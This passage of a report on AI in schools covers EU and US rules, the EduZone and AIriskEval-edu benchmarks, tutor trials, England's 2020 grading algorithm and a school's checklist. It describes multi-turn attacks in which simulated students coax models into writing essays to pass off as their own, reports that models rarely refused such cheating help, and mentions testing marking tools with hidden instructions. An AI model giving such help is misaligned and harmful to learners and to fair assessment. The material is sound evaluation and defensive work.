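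The list covers universities as well as schools. The essay tool falls under the second use, and software that monitors students by webcam during exams falls under the fourth. A chatbot that only explains photosynthesis isn't on the list, but a tutoring program that scores pupils and uses the scores to choose their next lesson probably is. The duties for these uses begin in December 2027.

The EU's list covers decisions about learners, while most of the detail in England's standards concerns conversations with them. The essay-marking tool therefore faces heavy duties in the EU and light ones in England, and a homework chatbot faces roughly the reverse. A careful supplier could follow the EU's requirements on marking accuracy and England's on tutor design, wherever it sells.

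One difference could cause problems for a supplier that sells the same tutor in both places. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutor that looks for distress in typed text is probably outside the ban. If the supplier adds voice, it will need to show that the detection serves safety.

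Federal guidance in the United States is much looser than the EU's rules. In a July 2025 letter, the Department of Education told schools and other grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI for teaching materials, tutoring and careers advice. It asked them to keep educators in charge, protect data and make the tools accessible. The letter set no tests or pass marks and has no equivalent of the EU's high-risk list. Federal law separately protects pupils' education records and the online data of children under 13. States and school districts decide most of the rest, so a supplier may face different questions in neighbouring towns.

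### Testing conversations with EduZone

Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EduZone*, built an automated test of how language models respond to harmful requests in a school setting. They collected 1,044 topics from American curricula in science, mathematics, computer science and world history, but used only 17 options in the main test: four topics from each subject and one with no set topic. They combined these with 13 ways that students or teachers use AI and 28 specific risks:

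13 × 17 × 28 = 6,188 scenarios

They removed 748 scenarios that attributed a teacher's misconduct to a student or the reverse. Three language models then voted on whether the remaining scenarios were plausible, which left 2,639. For each one, another model played a user with a hidden aim, such as getting an essay to hand in as their own work. It played this user in a single message, in a prewritten conversation of at least five messages, and in a live conversation of up to five messages that adapted to the replies.

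The attack succeeded if the tested model did what the user secretly wanted, even with a warning attached. Success rates for the ten models looked like this:

| Setting | Average | Best model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | Worst model overall (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 29.9% | 7.3% | 50.2% |
| Scripted conversation | 38.3% | 10.4% | 59.0% |
| Adaptive conversation | 53.6% | 16.6% | 80.5% |
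| **All settings** | **40.5%** | **11.4%** | **63.1%** |

Park and colleagues judged each conversation by its worst reply to a risky message, so part of the rise from single messages to conversations comes from having more chances for a bad reply, as with the repeated tries in *Humanity's First Exam*. The figure is still useful because pupils do ask more than once, but it doesn't prove that the attacker's skill caused the whole increase.

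The differences between risks were larger. Attacks aimed at student misconduct, such as cheating, succeeded 80.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for harmful content and 16.8 per cent for breaches of privacy. The models almost never refused to help a student cheat, presumably because a request for an essay looks innocent. A supplier that reports only how well its product blocks violence and pornography therefore omits the risk a school is most likely to face.

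Park and colleagues also tested several defences on 260 scenarios. With no defence, attacks succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. Telling the model that it was an educational assistant reduced this only to 37.9 per cent. The ShieldGemma filter reduced it to 35.6 per cent in its standard form and to 11.7 per cent once the researchers gave it their list of educational risks. Before using the adapted filter, a supplier should count how many honest questions it blocks.

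EduZone's prompts are deliberate attacks, so its results don't show how often ordinary pupils get harmful answers. Most of the ten models are small or cheap, and all were tested without the filters and dashboards that a school product would add. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote the attacks, graded the replies and was also one of the models tested, although its grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 200. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the test's American curricula limit how far the results apply elsewhere. Above all, no pupils took part, so the test can't show whether a safer model helps anyone learn.

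### Checking explanations with AIriskEval-edu

A tutor can also fail by explaining badly. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *AIriskEval-edu*, assembled 1,639 short explanations of 170 school questions in science, language and social studies, and labelled each for five risks:

| Part of the rubric | What counts as a risk |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | A false or invented claim |
| Depth and completeness | An answer without enough reasoning |
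| Focus and relevance | Unnecessary material that distracts the learner |
| Appropriateness for the level | Language or ideas too hard for the pupil's age |
| Ideological bias | Stereotypes or slanted framing |

Human teachers wrote 139 of the explanations. Language models produced nearly all the others by imitating six kinds of teacher, including a rambling one, a sarcastic one and one who gets facts wrong. For the newer half of the collection, the researchers also marked the words that caused each problem and described what was wrong. These notes let a teacher check a warning quickly instead of having to trust it.

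The aim was to test whether a model could act as an automatic reviewer. On the newer explanations, GPT 5.5 mislabelled factual accuracy 5.1 per cent of the time and completeness 22.8 per cent of the time. After training on similar examples, a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, mislabelled completeness 2.3 per cent of the time, though it did slightly worse than GPT 5.5 on factual accuracy. A school or supplier could run a model of that size on its own computer, without sending pupils' work to an outside company.

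Only 139 of the 785 newer explanations were incomplete, so a reviewer that never raised a warning would be wrong about completeness 17.7 per cent of the time. GPT 5.5 was wrong more often than that, probably because it applied a different standard of completeness from the researchers. An overall error rate also does not show which kinds of mistakes a reviewer makes. The best version of Llama mislabelled 5.3 per cent of the 1,500 machine-written explanations for factual accuracy, or about 80. If all 80 were missed errors, it overlooked 29 per cent of the 278 inaccurate explanations.

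The flaws are also artificial. The researchers derived most labels from the kind of teacher the model was imitating, and two experienced teachers reviewed about 30 per cent of them. The trained model may partly have learned to recognise a rambling style, which could be less obvious in a real tutor. Irigoyen and colleagues leave conversations to future work, so the collection can't be used to identify a tutor that explains well once and then gives in when the pupil demands the answer. Like EduZone, it doesn't measure what pupils learn.

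### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials can measure learning, and three from 2026 gave very different results: Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, *One Click Away* by Oreopoulos and Low, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* by Liu and colleagues.

| Place | How students got the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
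| Tennessee | It was available inside Khan Academy, an online learning platform, in 18 middle schools | Small gains, similar to those from the platform without a tutor |
| A US university | Some sections of a course had access to it, across 30 instructors | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread. If scores follow a normal curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 moves them to about the 36th. The gain in Sierra Leone was larger than the progress pupils there typically make in a year.

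How students used the tutors probably explains much of the difference. In Sierra Leone, a teacher made the tutor part of the lesson. In Tennessee, students seldom opened it. When few students use a tutor, a trial that counts everyone offered it shows little effect, even if the tutor helps those who use it. If it raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations for the 10 per cent who used it and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.02 standard deviations. That average is still the right figure for a school deciding whether to pay, because the school would be buying access for everyone.

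The university result is the most worrying, but the fall in grades alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise, or instructors may have changed how they taught. The trials also measured different things, since a final grade depends partly on the instructor's marking while a mathematics score comes from a test. The fall can't be due to students with the tutor taking harder courses, because the comparison was between sections of the same course.

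Google tested its own product in Sierra Leone, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The stronger students gained most. *AI Classroom Tutors*, a government project page, describes tools that could support up to 450,000 children on free school meals in England and promises trials in real schools. Those trials should report results separately for pupils who start behind, because a tutor that helps stronger pupils most could raise the average and still widen the gap it is supposed to close.

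Most schools are too small to run such a trial alone. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of pupils needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.26² ≈ 232

That is 464 pupils in all, and more if the school assigns whole classes instead of individuals. A trial that splits a year group of 180 in half could reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 or larger. Schools need to pool their results or rely on trials in similar schools. The Department for Education's *Approaches to developing the education technology EdTech impact testbed scoping report* describes a pilot Evidence Board that assesses the evidence for a small number of products, which could eventually spare schools some of this work.

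### England's 2020 grading algorithm

In 2020, the government cancelled school examinations in England because of the pandemic. The examinations regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For large groups, its algorithm used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. It used the school's past results and its current pupils' earlier attainment to predict how many of each grade the school should get, then assigned those grades in order of rank.

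Suppose the algorithm predicted that a class of 25 would get no A*, two As, six Bs, nine Cs, six Ds, one E and one fail. The pupil ranked first got an A, however brilliant she was, because no A* was available. The pupil ranked last failed, even if the teacher expected everyone to pass.

When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Teachers had been generous overall, so many of the lowered grades may have been closer to what pupils would have got in an exam. But the method was uneven, because Ofqual relied partly or wholly on teachers' grades for small groups, and private schools tend to have smaller classes. The proportion of grades at private schools that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. After four days of protests, the government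 gave each pupil the higher of the two grades.

The algorithm kept national results similar to those of earlier years, as ministers had specified, so it would have passed verification. Its validation was much weaker. Ofqual tested possible models on data from 2019, but teachers hadn't ranked their pupils that year, so it used the order of the pupils' actual examination marks instead. This was equivalent to assuming that every teacher would rank every pupil perfectly. Ofqual could have randomly swapped some neighbouring pupils in the 2019 rankings and counted how many grades changed.

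Good averages also concealed unfair results for individuals. Comparing large groups of pupils can't reveal an exceptional student at a school with poor past results. Ofqual could have shown provisional grades to a few dozen schools in confidence before results day, and their teachers would probably have found such cases within hours. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two outside experts who might also have helped, but it objected to the confidentiality agreement they would have had to sign.

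The appeals process did not protect these pupils either. At first, a school could challenge errors in data or procedure, but a pupil could not challenge the ranking. The eventual fallback was also hurried. It raised the share of A and A* grades from about 28 to about 38 per cent, which left some universities with more qualified applicants than places. If the fallback had been ready for a decision point in July, ministers would have had a real choice before anyone saw a grade. Like Robodebt, the grading system did not use machine learning.

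### What a school can do before adopting a tool

Suppose a school wants to use the essay tool to mark 180 practice examinations. The school can't repeat the examination board's tests, but it can do a useful check in a few weeks. A university department could follow the same steps.

1. **Decide what the marks are for.** The school wants to give pupils quick feedback. It rules out using the tool's marks alone for predicted grades, because universities make offers based on those, or for moving pupils between classes. It also checks whether teachers could mark the essays in time if they shared the work.

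2. **Ask for evidence before a demonstration.** The company should supply its risk assessment, the exact version on sale and the serious-error rate for each group of pupils, with the number of essays behind it. It should also give evidence for each of England's standards that applies. Its error rate comes from examination essays by 16-year-olds, so it reveals little about essays by 13-year-olds. If the company can't produce these documents, the school can stop here.

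3. **Settle who may use the essays.** The school completes its data protection assessment with the company's help. Pupils own the copyright in their essays, and under England's standards the company needs a parent's permission to train on the work of anyone under 18. The contract should say so.

4. **Test it on the school's own essays.** Two teachers mark 60 old essays without seeing the tool's marks and agree on a mark for each, which takes about 20 hours. The school decides beforehand to reject the tool if it makes three or more serious errors. This rule would catch a tool with a 10 per cent error rate about 95 per cent of the time, and would wrongly reject one with a rate of 1.2 per cent only about 4 per cent of the time. It can't confirm the 2 per cent limit. Six similar schools that pooled their results would have 360 essays, enough to support that limit if the tool made no more than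 two serious errors.

5. **Try to fool it.** A teacher and a few older pupils spend an afternoon submitting blank pages, memorised essays and essays with hidden instructions. The school should do this even if the product has a certificate. Powell, in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, makes the same point about accredited web filters, which schools still need to test and review.

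6. **Run a pilot for one term.** Only the teachers' marks count. Staff first take the training in the Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025). The school then records how much time the tool saves after corrections, and compares the next essay that pupils write unaided with those of classes whose feedback came from teachers. With so few pupils, only a large difference would be convincing, but the school might notice that pupils have begun to copy the tool's favourite phrases.

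7. **Name the person who can switch it off.** That person needs written grounds for doing so, such as a badly wrong mark that the company can't explain within a week. The school tells pupils and parents that it uses AI, and a teacher who hasn't seen the tool's mark re-marks any essay that a pupil questions.

8. **Check again after every update and before each year's mock examinations.** Running the 60 essays through a new version takes minutes, because the teachers' marks already exist, although the school should replace some of the essays each year. When the contract ends, the school keeps the marks it needs and gets written confirmation that the company has deleted the essays.
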